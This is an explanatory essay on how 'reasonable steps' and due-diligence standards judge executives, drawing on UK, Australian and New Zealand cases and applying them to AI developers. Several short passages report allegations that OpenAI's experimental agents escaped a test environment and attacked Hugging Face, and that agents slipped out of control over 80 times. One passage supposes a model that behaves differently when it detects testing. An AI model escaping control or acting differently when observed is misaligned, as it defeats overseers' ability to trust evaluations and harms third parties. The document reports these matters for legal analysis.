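# What "reasonable steps" can require of executives when the science of AI risk is unsettled

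## What is a reasonable-steps standard, and which executives does it bind?

A reasonable-steps standard is a legal test that compares a manager's conduct with what a competent person in the same role, with the same responsibilities and in the same circumstances, would have done at the time. Regulators and courts apply it when an organisation has broken a rule or exposed people to a risk. Several legislatures have built the test into personal accountability regimes, under which named managers, as well as their firm, can face sanctions for failures in the area they run. Senior bankers and insurers in the United Kingdom and Australia work under such regimes, and company officers in Australia and New Zealand owe a similar duty over health and safety at work. The financial regimes do not cover the companies that build advanced AI, so for most decisions an AI executive makes, the standard is an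 analogy or something a future law might adopt.

The analogy is hard to apply because the test depends on what a competent person would have known, which is disputed in AI. Much of the evidence about a model's dangers comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could carry out, or give serious help with, something such as a major cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon. Testers usually set the model tasks that stand in for parts of the dangerous activity, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and infer from the results what it could do elsewhere.

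Misalignment is a different worry, in which a model pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, describes a possible example. It alleges that in July 2026 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days.

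Many developers also publish a safety framework, a policy stating which risks the company tests for and what it will do if a model reaches given thresholds. A company might promise to hold back any model that gives real help with a biological weapon until stronger safeguards are in place.

### The UK duty of responsibility

The clearest example of the standard is the duty of responsibility in UK financial services, which makes a senior manager liable for not taking reasonable steps to avoid the firm's breach. Parliament created it after the financial crisis, following a parliamentary commission on banking standards. Two regulators can enforce the duty: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how financial firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the soundness of the banks and insurers it supervises. The duty has applied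 to senior managers at banks since 10 May 2016, according to the FCA's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* (2017). The FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026) records that the wider regime spread across the financial sector in stages up to 2019.

The duty is in section 66A(5) of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* and has three elements, all of which the regulator must establish.

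The regulator can act under this duty only if the firm has contravened a "relevant requirement", meaning one under the Act or certain other financial legislation. If the firm has not, the manager is not liable under this duty, however careless they were. The manager may also dispute the firm's breach. Under *DEPP 6.2 Deciding whether to take action*, part of the FCA's manual on its use of penalty powers, a finding by a court, a tribunal or the FCA's own decision committee does not bind a manager who took no part in those proceedings. If a bank settles and accepts that it broke the rules, its former head of operations can still argue that it did not.

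The second element is that the manager was responsible, at the time of the breach, for managing an activity in which it occurred. Firms have to give the regulator a statement of each senior manager's responsibilities and keep a map of who runs what. The FCA starts from those documents, then looks at how the firm operated in practice, using meeting minutes, emails, telephone recordings and organisation charts. Since April 2026 firms have had up to six months to notify changes to the statements and maps, so the FCA may come to rely more on the minutes and emails.

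The last element is the manager's failure to take reasonable steps. The FCA compares what the manager did with "such steps as a competent SMF [senior management function] manager would have taken" at that time, in the same position, with the same role and responsibilities, and in all the circumstances.

Each of those qualifications changes the result. "At that time" rules out judging a decision by what emerged later, and firms consulted on the 2017 guidance welcomed the FCA's position that it would not apply standards retrospectively. Because the standard refers to position and role, the regulator may expect less of a non-executive director than of the executive who ran the business, and less of someone three weeks into a job than of someone three years in. But "competent" means that executives get no allowance for lacking the ability to do their job, because the comparison is with someone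 who could do it.

The regulator bears the burden of proof. Parliament had earlier passed a law requiring managers to prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the requirement before it took effect. If the regulator succeeds, it can fine the manager whatever amount it considers appropriate, suspend the manager's approval or attach conditions to it for up to two years, limit how long the approval lasts, or publish a statement of the misconduct. The manager can take the decision to an independent tribunal.

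The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out plans to halve the regime's administrative burden. The government intends to take the rules on statements of responsibilities out of statute, and to let firms appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval. Managers appointed that way would have the same obligations as the rest. None of the listed changes removes the duty of responsibility.

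### The considerations that matter under uncertainty

The FCA uses a published list of 18 considerations, which it describes as non-exhaustive, to decide whether a manager took reasonable steps. Many concern ordinary management, such as handovers, reporting lines and checks on staff competence. The ones below matter most when nobody can be sure how dangerous an activity is.

The FCA considers whether the manager used reasonable care with the information available and whether they reached a reasonable conclusion on which to act. A manager can meet one of these tests and fail the other, for example by reading every report but drawing a foolish inference, or by reasoning sensibly from a summary they should never have relied on. None of the factors the FCA lists makes liability depend on whether the conclusion turned out to be right.

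Information that reaches a senior executive has usually passed through several people with an interest in how it looks, so the list includes, where appropriate, "corroborating, challenging and considering the wider implications" of it. This is probably the most demanding item for an executive holding a reassuring test report, because reading the report and believing it may not be enough.

A manager who is not an expert in an area can fall short by failing to get an adequate explanation of problems in it, or by failing to obtain independent expert opinion, from inside or outside the firm, where appropriate. The guidance does not cover what a manager should do when two competent experts give opposite answers. That gap is large in AI but tolerable in banking, where specialists mostly agree on what a sound control looks like.

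A manager may delegate a task if it is reasonable to do so, if the delegate has the capacity, knowledge, seniority and skill for it, and if the manager oversees the work effectively. The manager must also keep an appropriate level of understanding of the delegated work. An executive who passes model safety to a capable head of research has taken a reasonable step, but can still fall short of the standard by losing track of what that person is finding. Similarly, a manager who takes part in a group decision should have informed themselves of the relevant matters beforehand.

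The FCA pays particular attention to growth. It counts it against managers if they allowed the business to expand or restructure without reasonably assessing the risks, or if they inadequately monitored highly profitable activities and the people behind them. The drafters presumably had trading desks in mind. Under the same reasoning, an AI company's most commercially promising model would get the closest scrutiny, when the company most wants to release it.

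Two further items concern what the manager knew or should have known, one about regulators' concerns and the other about suspected breaches inside the firm. Not knowing helps the manager only if a competent person in the same role would also not have known.

One can object that the list of 18 considerations is too open to guide anybody. When a respondent to the FCA's consultation asked for a single combined list from both regulators, the FCA declined, replying that neither regulator's guidance is prescriptive and that the right steps vary from case to case. Leaving the list open makes sense because a fixed checklist would age badly and invite managers to tick boxes. The openness causes few problems in finance because managers can also draw on detailed rulebooks, decades of supervision, and a shared sense among bankers of how to run a bank. An AI executive given the same considerations would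 have far less to help interpret them.

### How it differs from other kinds of liability

Suppose an AI model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computer network. The law could respond in several ways, which differ in whose conduct matters and what someone has to prove.

Under strict liability, if a court treated the model as a product and found it defective, the company would pay for the harm even if it had tested the model thoroughly. In an ordinary negligence claim against the company, the central issue is the care taken by the company as a whole. The hospital would have to show that the company fell below a reasonable standard of care and that this caused the hospital's loss. It would not have to trace the failing to any particular manager, and the company would pay the damages.

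A reasonable-steps standard applies to an individual's conduct. Under the UK duty, once the firm has committed a breach, the regulator must still show what the manager should have done and did not do. It does not have to show that anyone lost money, and the result is a penalty or a restriction on the manager's career, not compensation for a victim.

Offences of intent or knowledge require more than a failure to take reasonable steps. The same section of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* contains both the duty of responsibility and a provision that lets a regulator act against a person who was "knowingly concerned" in a firm's breach. A manager who did not know what was going on is not liable under the second provision, but can still be liable under the duty of responsibility if a competent person would have found out. The UK also has a criminal offence for senior managers whose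 decision causes a financial institution to fail, which applies only if the manager was aware of the risk and their conduct fell far below what one could reasonably expect.

UK regulators can also act against senior managers under conduct rules, which people often confuse with the duty of responsibility. These rules require senior managers to take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under effective control and compliant with regulation. A manager can break them directly, so the regulator does not need to base its case on a breach by the firm. The PRA relied on a conduct rule, not the duty of responsibility, when it fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB Bank.

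### Four regimes compared

The standard applies to the person formally responsible for the activity in question, called the named executive here. This person is a senior manager in UK financial law, an accountable person in Australian financial law, and an officer in workplace-safety law. Australia's standard for finance is in the *Financial Accountability Regime Act 2023*, which two regulators administer jointly. For workplace safety, every Australian jurisdiction except Victoria has adopted a model law dating from 2011. New Zealand's Health and Safety at Work Act 2015 follows that model closely, and a court convicted Tony Gibson, the former chief executive of Ports of Auckland, under the New Zealand Act. The table gives that Act's original wording.

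| Regime | Who is bound | Core wording | Who proves what | Sanction on the individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK duty of responsibility | Senior managers at authorised financial firms | Steps reasonably expected of a person in that position to avoid the firm's breach | The regulator proves the breach, the manager's responsibility and the missing steps | Fine with no fixed ceiling; suspension or conditions for up to two years; time-limited approval; public statement |
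| Australian Financial Accountability Regime | Accountable persons at banks, insurers and pension-fund trustees | Reasonable steps to prevent matters that would, or would be likely to, damage the firm's prudential standing or lead to a material breach of listed laws | The regulator must be satisfied of a failure serious enough to justify disqualification; the decision is reviewable | Proportionate cut in variable pay, down to zero; disqualification; a fine only for involvement in the firm's breach |
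| Australian workplace-safety law | Officers of any business | Due diligence to ensure that the business complies, including reasonable steps to understand hazards, fund controls and verify their use | The prosecutor proves the offence beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal fine; prison possible for reckless conduct |
| New Zealand workplace-safety law | Officers of any business | Due diligence, with the care and skill of a reasonable officer in the same circumstances | The prosecutor proves the offence beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal fine; prison possible for reckless conduct |

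The duties in the table differ most in what has to go wrong before an executive can be held liable. Under the UK duty, the firm must already have committed a breach. The Australian financial duty covers matters "likely" to damage the firm or lead to a breach. Under Australian workplace-safety law, a court can convict an officer whether or not it has convicted the business. An AI law modelled on the UK duty would do little until there were also rules that AI developers could breach, whereas a due-diligence duty could require executives to address the danger even without such rules.

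The Australian financial regime is also milder towards individuals than its wording suggests. An accountable person who fails to take reasonable steps can lose a bonus or a career, but the Act provides no fine for that failure alone. A fine requires something more, such as being knowingly concerned in the firm's own contravention. The regime is strict, however, about shared responsibility. Where two people hold the same responsibility, each owes the full duty, so neither can excuse themselves by blaming the other.

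The *Financial Accountability Regime Act 2023* also briefly describes reasonable steps. They include appropriate governance, control and risk management, safeguards against inappropriate delegation, procedures for finding and fixing problems, and appropriate action on suspected non-compliance. This list overlaps heavily with the British one, which suggests that the core of the standard is fairly stable in finance.

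### What executives of AI developers face today

The UK duty applies to an executive of an AI developer only if the company is also an authorised financial firm and the executive holds a senior management function there. It covers a bank's senior manager who brings in an AI model, as UK regulators have made clear, but not the executive who sold the bank the model. California's 2025 law on frontier AI developers and the European Union's AI Act penalise companies and create no equivalent duty for a named executive.

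Workplace-safety law is a partial exception. It binds the officers of any company that does business in Australia or New Zealand, including AI companies, and the duty protects employees and anyone else the work puts at risk. It would plainly cover a badly run data centre, but it is much less certain to cover the release of a dangerous model, and no court has decided a case on that question.

In the United States, the main general source of personal duties is company law, above all that of Delaware, where OpenAI's for-profit parent and many other large companies are incorporated. Delaware directors owe a duty of oversight, which dates from *Caremark* (1996). They breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting problems, or if they consciously ignore the problems it reports. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned contaminated ice cream, the Delaware Supreme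 Court held that a board must make a good-faith effort to monitor a risk central to the business, in that case food safety. In 2023 the Court of Chancery held, in litigation over McDonald's, that officers also owe a duty of oversight, generally limited to their own area. Safety seems to be the equivalent central risk for an AI developer, but that is an argument by analogy, not a holding.

Delaware's oversight duty is much weaker than a reasonable-steps standard. The claimant must show bad faith, which means something close to knowing neglect, so an executive who tried but did it badly is normally safe from an oversight claim. Officers can also face claims for gross negligence, but those too require more than ordinary carelessness. An oversight claim belongs to the company. Stockholders usually sue on its behalf, and any money goes to the company, not to people the product hurt. Courts have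 also been reluctant to extend oversight from legal compliance to business risk. In 2009 the Court of Chancery refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for failing to foresee losses on subprime mortgages. Courts might also treat a danger that no law yet addresses as business risk. In 2025 Delaware's legislature narrowed the range of company records that stockholders can inspect, which makes oversight claims harder to assemble.

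State attorneys general have recently opened a more direct route to holding executives liable. On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026) described the suit as the first by a state against the two. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) seeks to hold Altman personally liable, and its counts against all the defendants include deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, gross negligence and strict product liability. The negligence count alleges that each defendant had a duty to take "all reasonable precautions" to make sure that ChatGPT was safe to use. Of the pleadings against AI executives described here, this one comes closest to the language of reasonable steps.

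The theory behind it is different, however. The state alleges, but has yet to prove, that Altman personally directed the product's design and safety policies, chose which features went into production, and released the GPT-4o version without sufficient safety review, while the company ignored precautions its own scientists urged. American courts generally hold company officers liable for wrongs they take part in, not merely for holding office, so Florida has to show what Altman did. Under a duty like the British one, a regulator could succeed by showing what a chief executive failed to do. Florida's consumer-protection statute falls somewhere between these two approaches. It allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the defendant "knew or should have known" that the conduct was unfair or deceptive.

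Texas followed in October 2026. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports a consumer-protection suit over a chatbot that allegedly often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children. Kite (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*, also lists Altman as a defendant and describes the case as concerning deceptive safety marketing and a failure to protect young users. Both states are thus pursuing a chief executive mainly over harms to ordinary users and over what the company told the public. Neither case centres on a decision to release a model after uncertain tests for catastrophic capabilities.

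The California suit is closer to that subject, but it names no executive. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The claims are for unfair business practices and public nuisance. The defendants are two OpenAI entities and "Does 1-100", placeholders that would let the state add people or companies later.

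## How have regulators and courts decided whether an executive did enough?

The suits against OpenAI and Altman are too recent to show how a court would judge an AI executive's decisions. Four decided cases, about a bank's computer systems, a port, a wealth manager and a transport depot, are better evidence. After something went wrong at each firm, a regulator argued that one senior executive should have done more beforehand, and that argument succeeded in two of the four cases.

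### Carlos Abarca and the supplier's letter

TSB is a British retail bank that split from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computers. The Spanish bank Sabadell made a takeover bid in 2015, and TSB decided to move to a new platform based on Sabadell's own. It hired Sabadell's IT subsidiaries, known together as SABIS, to build and run it. Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, managed the relationship with SABIS, whose Spanish arm he had run before joining TSB.

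According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), TSB switched a few services to the new platform well before the main move, including its mobile app and cash machines, and had problems with every one. In October 2017 Abarca and other executives reported that some of the incidents came from defects that testing had missed, and that recovery had been too slow. The same month, the chief risk officer told the board of a concern that TSB still did not understand the risks it was running through SABIS and the 85 other suppliers SABIS relied on. TSB postponed the main move from November 2017 to the following spring, and Abarca was instrumental in that decision. But the PRA's first finding against him was that he did not make sure the bank formally reassessed whether SABIS could do the job.

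The second was how he satisfied himself that SABIS was ready. TSB's executives filled in a grid of readiness questions and stored the evidence in a virtual data room, outside consultants wrote more than 40 reports, and the memorandum recommending the move ran to 972 pages. But Abarca relied heavily on one letter to judge whether SABIS itself was ready.

SABIS wrote the letter on 5 April 2018, just over two weeks before the move, after TSB asked for reassurance that the platform would perform as agreed. SABIS reported some test results and said it felt "comfortable" that the few remaining tests would reveal no cause for concern. Only the day before, it had asked its four most critical suppliers to confirm that they were ready, and three had replied. The fourth replied on 10 April, the day TSB's board met to decide whether to give up its fallback option with Lloyds. All but one of the confirmations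 came with caveats about unfinished tasks or tests.

This is why the PRA described the assurances as, to some extent, "forward looking statements of good intention or expectations" and not statements of fact. When a supplier writes that its remaining tests will go well, it is making a prediction, and even a sincere and well-founded prediction is not evidence that anyone has done the work. SABIS completed the outstanding tests on 17 April. Abarca signed his attestation to the board the same day without asking for an updated letter or fresh confirmations from the suppliers, and without checking whether SABIS had looked critically at what those suppliers had told it. He covered SABIS in one paragraph of the attestation, which he ended by stating that he was satisfied with its confirmation. The letter was in the data room but not in the board's papers, so those papers gave the directors his conclusion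 without the letter's caveats.

TSB moved over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018, knowing that going back would be practically impossible. The customer data transferred successfully, but online, telephone and branch services failed. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers and took until December to resolve fully. The PRA fined TSB £27 million, reduced to £18.9 million on settlement. It fined Abarca £116,600, 15 per cent of his income for the year, and reduced this to £81,620 because he settled early. The PRA made no finding that he had been dishonest or reckless, and accepted that he had believed throughout that TSB would not move until it was ready. Because he settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning.

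The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) concluded that Abarca's conduct "fell outside the range of reasonable responses" for a chief information officer in his position. It did not define the phrase, but a range implies that several responses would have been acceptable. Abarca could have asked for a new letter once the tests were finished, had his own staff examine how SABIS was managing its suppliers, or shown the board the letter with its caveats. The PRA did not have to decide which of these was best, or whether he should have delayed the move. This standard gives executives some protection when they choose between defensible options and the choice turns out badly, but much less when they never made the enquiries that would have shown them their options.

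### Tony Gibson and the night shift

On 30 August 2020, Pala'amo Kalati, a 31-year-old worker at the Port of Auckland, was securing containers on a ship during a night shift. A crane lifting two containers dislodged a third, which crushed him. The port prohibited anyone from being within three container widths, about 7.3 metres, of a working crane. A supervisor who knew the rule and where the crane was working had let Kalati and a colleague into the neighbouring bays.

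The company pleaded guilty to safety offences. The regulator, Maritime New Zealand, also prosecuted the chief executive, Tony Gibson, and a judge convicted him in November 2024 after a seven-week trial. The court fined him NZ$130,000 and ordered him to pay NZ$60,000 towards the prosecution's costs. Justice Gault (2026) dismissed his appeals against conviction and sentence in *Gibson v Maritime New Zealand* on 31 March 2026. Gibson's lawyer told the court that no officer of a large and complex business had previously received such a conviction under the 2015 Act.

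The prosecution had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a reasonable chief executive would have taken steps that Gibson did not take. His duty of due diligence did not require him to guarantee the port's safety, and the company's guilty plea proved nothing against him.

The prosecution succeeded on two points. Gibson had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the port had a clearly documented and properly implemented exclusion zone around its cranes, or to verify that such a zone was in place and working. According to the District Court of New Zealand's (2024) summary of the verdict, the trial judge was not satisfied of his guilt on a third point, which concerned how the port coordinated its crane operators and the workers on deck after it reorganised shifts for the pandemic.

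The case is uncomfortable because Gibson was, by most accounts, a good chief executive who cared about safety. He had expanded the safety team, brought in external auditors, introduced platforms that kept workers away from suspended containers, and run about 30 staff workshops a year. He never restricted safety spending. The prosecution's own expert thought he would go down to the terminal at 2 am if he believed there was a problem. Gault accepted nearly all of this and criticised the prosecution for understating it. But acting reasonably in most of the job did not excuse an unreasonable omission in one part of it.

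Gibson had failed to find out what happened on the night shift. Workers understood the three-container rule differently, partly because the training materials were confusing, and many ignored it at night. Gibson did not know this, but the court held that he should have known the port was bad at detecting such things. He was on notice, at the latest from the death of a worker driving a container carrier in 2018, that the company struggled to monitor how people did their work, as opposed to how the procedures described it. In March 2019 the board received a table of incidents and near misses, with a warning that the figures probably did not reflect actual events because staff were underreporting.

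The port's stevedoring manager had also proposed reorganising the workers into crews, each with a leader who could watch the crew's work. His superiors rejected the idea in 2019 without telling Gibson. The manager then ran a smaller trial, which Gibson supported, and made a second formal proposal in 2020, which the port also declined. The trial judge concluded that Gibson must have known about the second proposal.

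Gibson had set managers targets for the number of safety observations, and he reported the totals to the board, including eight night-time observations of the relevant work in May 2020. These totals showed that observations took place, but not whether they would catch people breaking the rule. Both sides agreed at the trial that the supervisors' regular checks on each shift were not effective.

The defence argued that Gibson had reasonably relied on this system and on the specialists and managers who ran it. Gault agreed that senior managers may rely on others when reasonable, and that nobody expected Gibson to know the details of how workers secured containers. He also accepted that Gibson could rely on expert advice that the three-container rule was suitable. But nobody had advised Gibson that the workers always followed it, and he could not reasonably have relied on such advice without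 a proper basis. An executive can therefore defer to specialists about whether a precaution is well designed and still have to find out whether people are following it.

The experts disagreed about whether Gibson had done enough. The main prosecution expert, an Australian accident investigator named Kahler, had reviewed documents and interview statements without speaking to the port's staff. The defence objected that he had no experience of New Zealand business or of corporate governance, and that he was describing best practice instead of reasonable practice. Defence witnesses, including the port's former chair, suggested that Gibson was doing at least as much as any comparable executive in the country. Gault held that the trial judge was entitled to prefer Kahler's evidence, because his assumptions about the night shift matched what the judge found from the workers' evidence. Gault thought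 the trial judge had been too quick to discount evidence of what other executives were doing, which is relevant, but agreed that it cannot settle the matter, because common practice may be inadequate.

The expert evidence also helped Gibson on the point he won. Kahler could not say how well New Zealand businesses generally handled structured changes to their operations, and the trial judge found no reliable evidence that the port handled them significantly worse than others did. Where nobody can say with authority what a competent executive would have done, the burden of proof favours the executive. This could matter a great deal in AI, where few people could yet give such evidence.

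Gibson complained throughout his appeal that the regulator had singled him out. The board had ultimate oversight of safety, ten managers reported to Gibson, and several people at the port had responsibilities for the risk that killed Kalati. Maritime New Zealand charged no other manager and no director. Gault accepted that responsibility was shared but treated the others' conduct as background, because the issue was whether Gibson himself had met the standard. This seems legally right, but it means that when several people could have done more, the regulator's choice of whom to charge largely determines who is convicted.

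Gault was more sympathetic to a related complaint, that the trial judge had held Gibson's hands-on style against him. He said it would defeat the purpose of the Act if chief executives could avoid responsibility by staying remote from operations while more involved ones faced a higher standard.

### Executives who won

John Pottage ran the UK wealth management business of the Swiss bank UBS. Employees there had used client accounts for unauthorised trades, and in 2009 UBS accepted that its controls had been inadequate and agreed to pay an £8 million fine. The Financial Services Authority, the FCA's predecessor, then tried to fine Pottage £100,000. The Law Gazette reported its argument that the firm's systems had inherent flaws and that he should have carried out a "systematic overhaul" sooner. Pinsent Masons' *FSA "did not establish misconduct" from alleged CEO compliance failures, tribunal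 says* quotes the rule he had allegedly broken, which was almost the same as the conduct rule later used against Abarca.

The Upper Tribunal cleared Pottage in April 2012. He had made an initial assessment of the business when he took over, and the Law Gazette's *Financial services* reports that the tribunal found too little evidence apparent to him at that stage to show he needed to "dig deeper" in challenging his team. Problems emerged later, and he dealt with them as they arose before a wider review began in July 2007. The tribunal held that waiting until then to begin the review was not "beyond the bounds of reasonableness", a test that closely resembles the one the PRA applied to Abarca eleven years later. RPC's *Not so credible deterrence* points out that the tribunal went further than finding the case unproved and positively agreed that what Pottage had done in the meantime amounted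 to reasonable steps.

Mitchell Doble was the sole director of Miller Logistics, an Australian company that operated a transport depot where a forklift struck and seriously injured a truck driver. Prosecutors charged him under the New South Wales version of the due-diligence duty that Gibson owed. According to BN Law's *Not all diligence is due*, they alleged that the company had not marked out lanes and exclusion zones, put up physical barriers, or checked that people at the site were observing a "3 metre rule". The court acquitted Doble on 8 March 2024, although the case looks very similar to the Auckland one (Morris and McCrea, 2024).

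Doble had taken an active interest in safety and relied on his chief health and safety adviser. The court found that the prosecution had not proved a failure of due diligence. In the Gibson case, Maritime New Zealand argued that this decision was wrong and that Doble should have questioned what his adviser told him. Gault called the argument a distraction. He thought the Australian court was right to focus on whether Doble's steps and his reliance on the adviser were reasonable, and he did not see the two results as inconsistent.

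Two months later a Queensland court acquitted another managing director, who had relied on an operations manager responsible for safety. Forno (2024), in *Officer acquitted of alleged breach of WHS due diligence duty*, wrote that officers who delegate to qualified and experienced employees can take some comfort from this, though they must still oversee the system. Forno's firm represented the defendant, which may explain some of the optimism. Mills Oakley's *Officer Prosecutions* is more cautious and describes problems with using either Australian acquittal as a precedent. One reason for caution about Doble's acquittal is that the trial judge in Gibson's case thought the prosecutors in Doble's case had not properly directed the court to what Doble had failed to do. An executive whose case is better prosecuted might not be acquitted.

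### What made the difference

The information the executive already had, and what a competent person would have done on receiving it, best explain the differences between these cases. Good character and general diligence do not explain the results, since Gibson had plenty of both. The seriousness of the firm's failure does not explain them either, since UBS paid £8 million and its chief executive was cleared.

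Abarca and Gibson had both received warnings about the danger and about the means they were using to check on it. Abarca knew that earlier testing had missed defects, and knew of the risk that SABIS's management of its suppliers left TSB with too little visibility. Gibson's board had received a report that its own safety figures were probably wrong. After those warnings, another reassuring letter from SABIS or another month of safety figures was weak evidence unless somebody checked it independently. Pottage's first assessment had given him too little reason to distrust what his team told him, so the tribunal did not expect him to check it independently.

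This fits the FCA's expectation that managers will corroborate and challenge information where appropriate. The cases suggest that this becomes appropriate, at the latest, when the executive has reason to think the reporting is unreliable. An AI executive might learn, for example, that a model had behaved differently in testing because it could tell it was being tested. The executive would then have grounds to doubt later reassuring results from the same tests, even if each result accurately described how the model behaved in the test.

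The two losing executives also relied on written arrangements that did not match what people did. TSB's contracts with its suppliers followed the PRA's outsourcing rules, and the port had its three-container rule. The PRA said that the bank's actual oversight had to meet the intent of the contract, and at sentencing Gault thought that the existence of the port's rule added little in Gibson's favour. A policy may even count slightly against an executive, because it shows that the company had recognised the danger and decided what to do about it. An AI company that publishes a safety framework and then releases a model without completing the tests described in the framework would be open to the same criticism.

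Timing is harder to generalise about. Both Pottage and Gibson were already improving their firms' controls when the events took place. Kahler seemed to accept that the port might have avoided the accident in Auckland if it had had six more months. The tribunal considered Pottage's pace reasonable, whereas the court found Gibson's too slow over the 15 months covered by the charge. The seriousness of the risk probably explains part of the difference, since a port cannot safely leave people under suspended containers while it works on its systems. But neither decision sets a rule for how quickly an executive must act, and a competent lawyer could have found either result hard to predict.

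These cases are of limited use for AI because the danger and the remedy were well understood in all of them. The port did not need research to know that a falling container can kill, and it introduced additional physical controls soon after Kalati's death. At TSB, the unfinished tests were on a list. The law required executives to find out what someone in the organisation, or at its supplier, already knew or could easily have discovered.

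The Auckland case involved developing knowledge in one respect. Gault accepted that New Zealand executives were still learning to manage critical risks systematically, and that many companies' systems were immature in 2020. This did not help Gibson, because the idea of prioritizing the most serious risks was not new. Immature management methods are therefore a weak excuse when the danger is plain.

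AI executives often face a different difficulty, because even properly run tests may miss a danger that nobody yet knows how to test for reliably. Suppose that a developer finishes every planned dangerous-capability evaluation, the results are reassuring, and an independent team confirms that the staff ran the tests exactly as they reported. The executive has then done what Abarca did not. But verification of the kind these cases demand would show only that the tests were genuine and complete, not that they could find the danger. Courts have come closer to that situation in cases where knowledge of the danger was still developing, such as the English noise-injury case *Baker v Quantum*.

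### Judging a decision after the disaster

In each of these cases, the people judging the executive knew what had happened next. People who know that an event occurred tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested how this bias affects judgments about precautions.

The researchers gave 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour audio recording with slides about a city that had built a drawbridge. In winter, ice or debris could lodge under the bridge and cause a flood. Employing someone to raise the bridge would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cause about $1 million of damage. The researchers told the students that the precaution was therefore worth taking if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10 per cent a year, and asked them to estimate that chance from the evidence.

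One group heard the evidence presented as a planning hearing, before any flood, and decided whether the city should hire the operator. A second group heard essentially the same evidence presented as a trial, in which the city had decided against an operator, a flood had damaged a bakery, and the students had to decide whether the city was liable. A third group heard the trial with a warning about hindsight and a request from the judge to think of all the ways events might have turned out differently.

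In the planning hearing, 6 of the 25 students (24 per cent) wanted to hire the operator. In the ordinary trial, 15 of 26 (58 per cent) found the city liable for not hiring one. The warning made almost no difference, as 14 of the 25 students who received it (56 per cent) still found the city liable. Most students who knew about the flood therefore faulted the city for a decision that about three-quarters of those who didn't know about it would have made.

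With groups this small, the size of the effect is uncertain. The gap is 33 percentage points when the two trial groups are combined, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 11 to 54. The students decided alone rather than as a jury, and nobody told them which side had the burden of proof, an instruction that would have helped the city in a real trial. A trial may also prompt people to look for someone to blame in a way that a planning meeting does not. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge these limits. They add that part of the error may have been the first group's, because people may underestimate dangers that have not yet materialised. But the evidence in the recording gives the first group some support, since the river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the previous 60 years and had never risen as high as the new bridge.

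Direct replications of the drawbridge experiment are hard to find, so its exact percentages deserve little weight. The evidence for hindsight bias in general is much stronger. Earlier experiments found it in surgeons and physicians judging medical cases, and telling people about the bias repeatedly failed to remove it. Later research by Chris Guthrie, Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich found it in American judges too, although Reid Hastie and Kip Viscusi found judges less susceptible than jurors.

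The FCA's promise not to apply standards retrospectively protects a manager from a regulator who would judge a 2023 decision by a rule or expectation from 2026. That is a real problem, but a different one. In the drawbridge experiment, every group used the same 10 per cent threshold, but the flood seemed more likely to some groups than to others.

The FCA's test also refers to what a competent manager would have done "at that time", which addresses the problem of hindsight more directly. But the judge gave the students in both trial groups a similar instruction, to assess the probability on the information available when the city made its decision, and most of them still found the city liable. Without an instruction to ignore the outcome, a decision-maker might openly treat it as evidence, so the instruction is necessary, but the experiment gives little reason to think it is enough.

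Professional decision-makers may do better than students. The trial judge in Gibson's case said he was conscious of the danger, and Gault quoted the New Zealand Supreme Court's view that judges will recognise hindsight bias and adjust for it. The results offer some support for this, because the tribunal cleared Pottage even though his firm's failures were by then notorious, and the judge who convicted Gibson acquitted him on the pandemic allegation while knowing that a man had died. But when considering the sentence, Gault pointed to how quickly the port had installed extra controls after the death. That speed is good evidence that the controls were available and affordable, but much weaker evidence of how necessary they would have seemed to a busy chief executive the month before.

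Documents written before the event protect an executive from hindsight better than the promise does. The criticisms of Abarca and Gibson rest largely on such documents, including the October 2017 report on TSB's early launches, the caveats in the supplier's letter, and the warning about the port's safety figures. A reader does not need to know about the failed weekend or the accident to see why each document called for a response. But hindsight can still affect which documents seem important. An investigator who knows what happened will look for the warning that came true, and may give little thought to the many others the executive received at the same time that came to nothing.

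This problem is likely to be worse for AI than it was for the bridge, the bank or the port. The students had 60 years of river levels and an agreed threshold. An executive deciding whether to release a model has no comparable record of past disasters from which to estimate the chance of one, and experts disagree widely about that chance. A later judge would therefore have little evidence to counter the effect of knowing that the disaster happened. Attempts to reduce hindsight bias had some success when people had to write down reasons why events might have turned out differently. An executive can do something similar in advance by recording which warnings were available, how likely each one seemed and why, and what evidence would have changed the decision.

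## What have regulators said the standard means for AI?

In UK finance, the duty of responsibility already covers senior managers whose firms use AI, so regulators have had to consider what reasonable steps involve when a model does part of the work. They have said plainly that the managers remain accountable, but have been much less clear about how much checking is enough.

The House of Commons Treasury Committee published a report on AI in financial services on 20 January 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the committee concluded that the FCA and the PRA were not doing enough to manage the risks. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on the level of assurance the FCA expects from senior managers for harm caused through AI. Assurance here means the evidence a manager needs before relying on a system.

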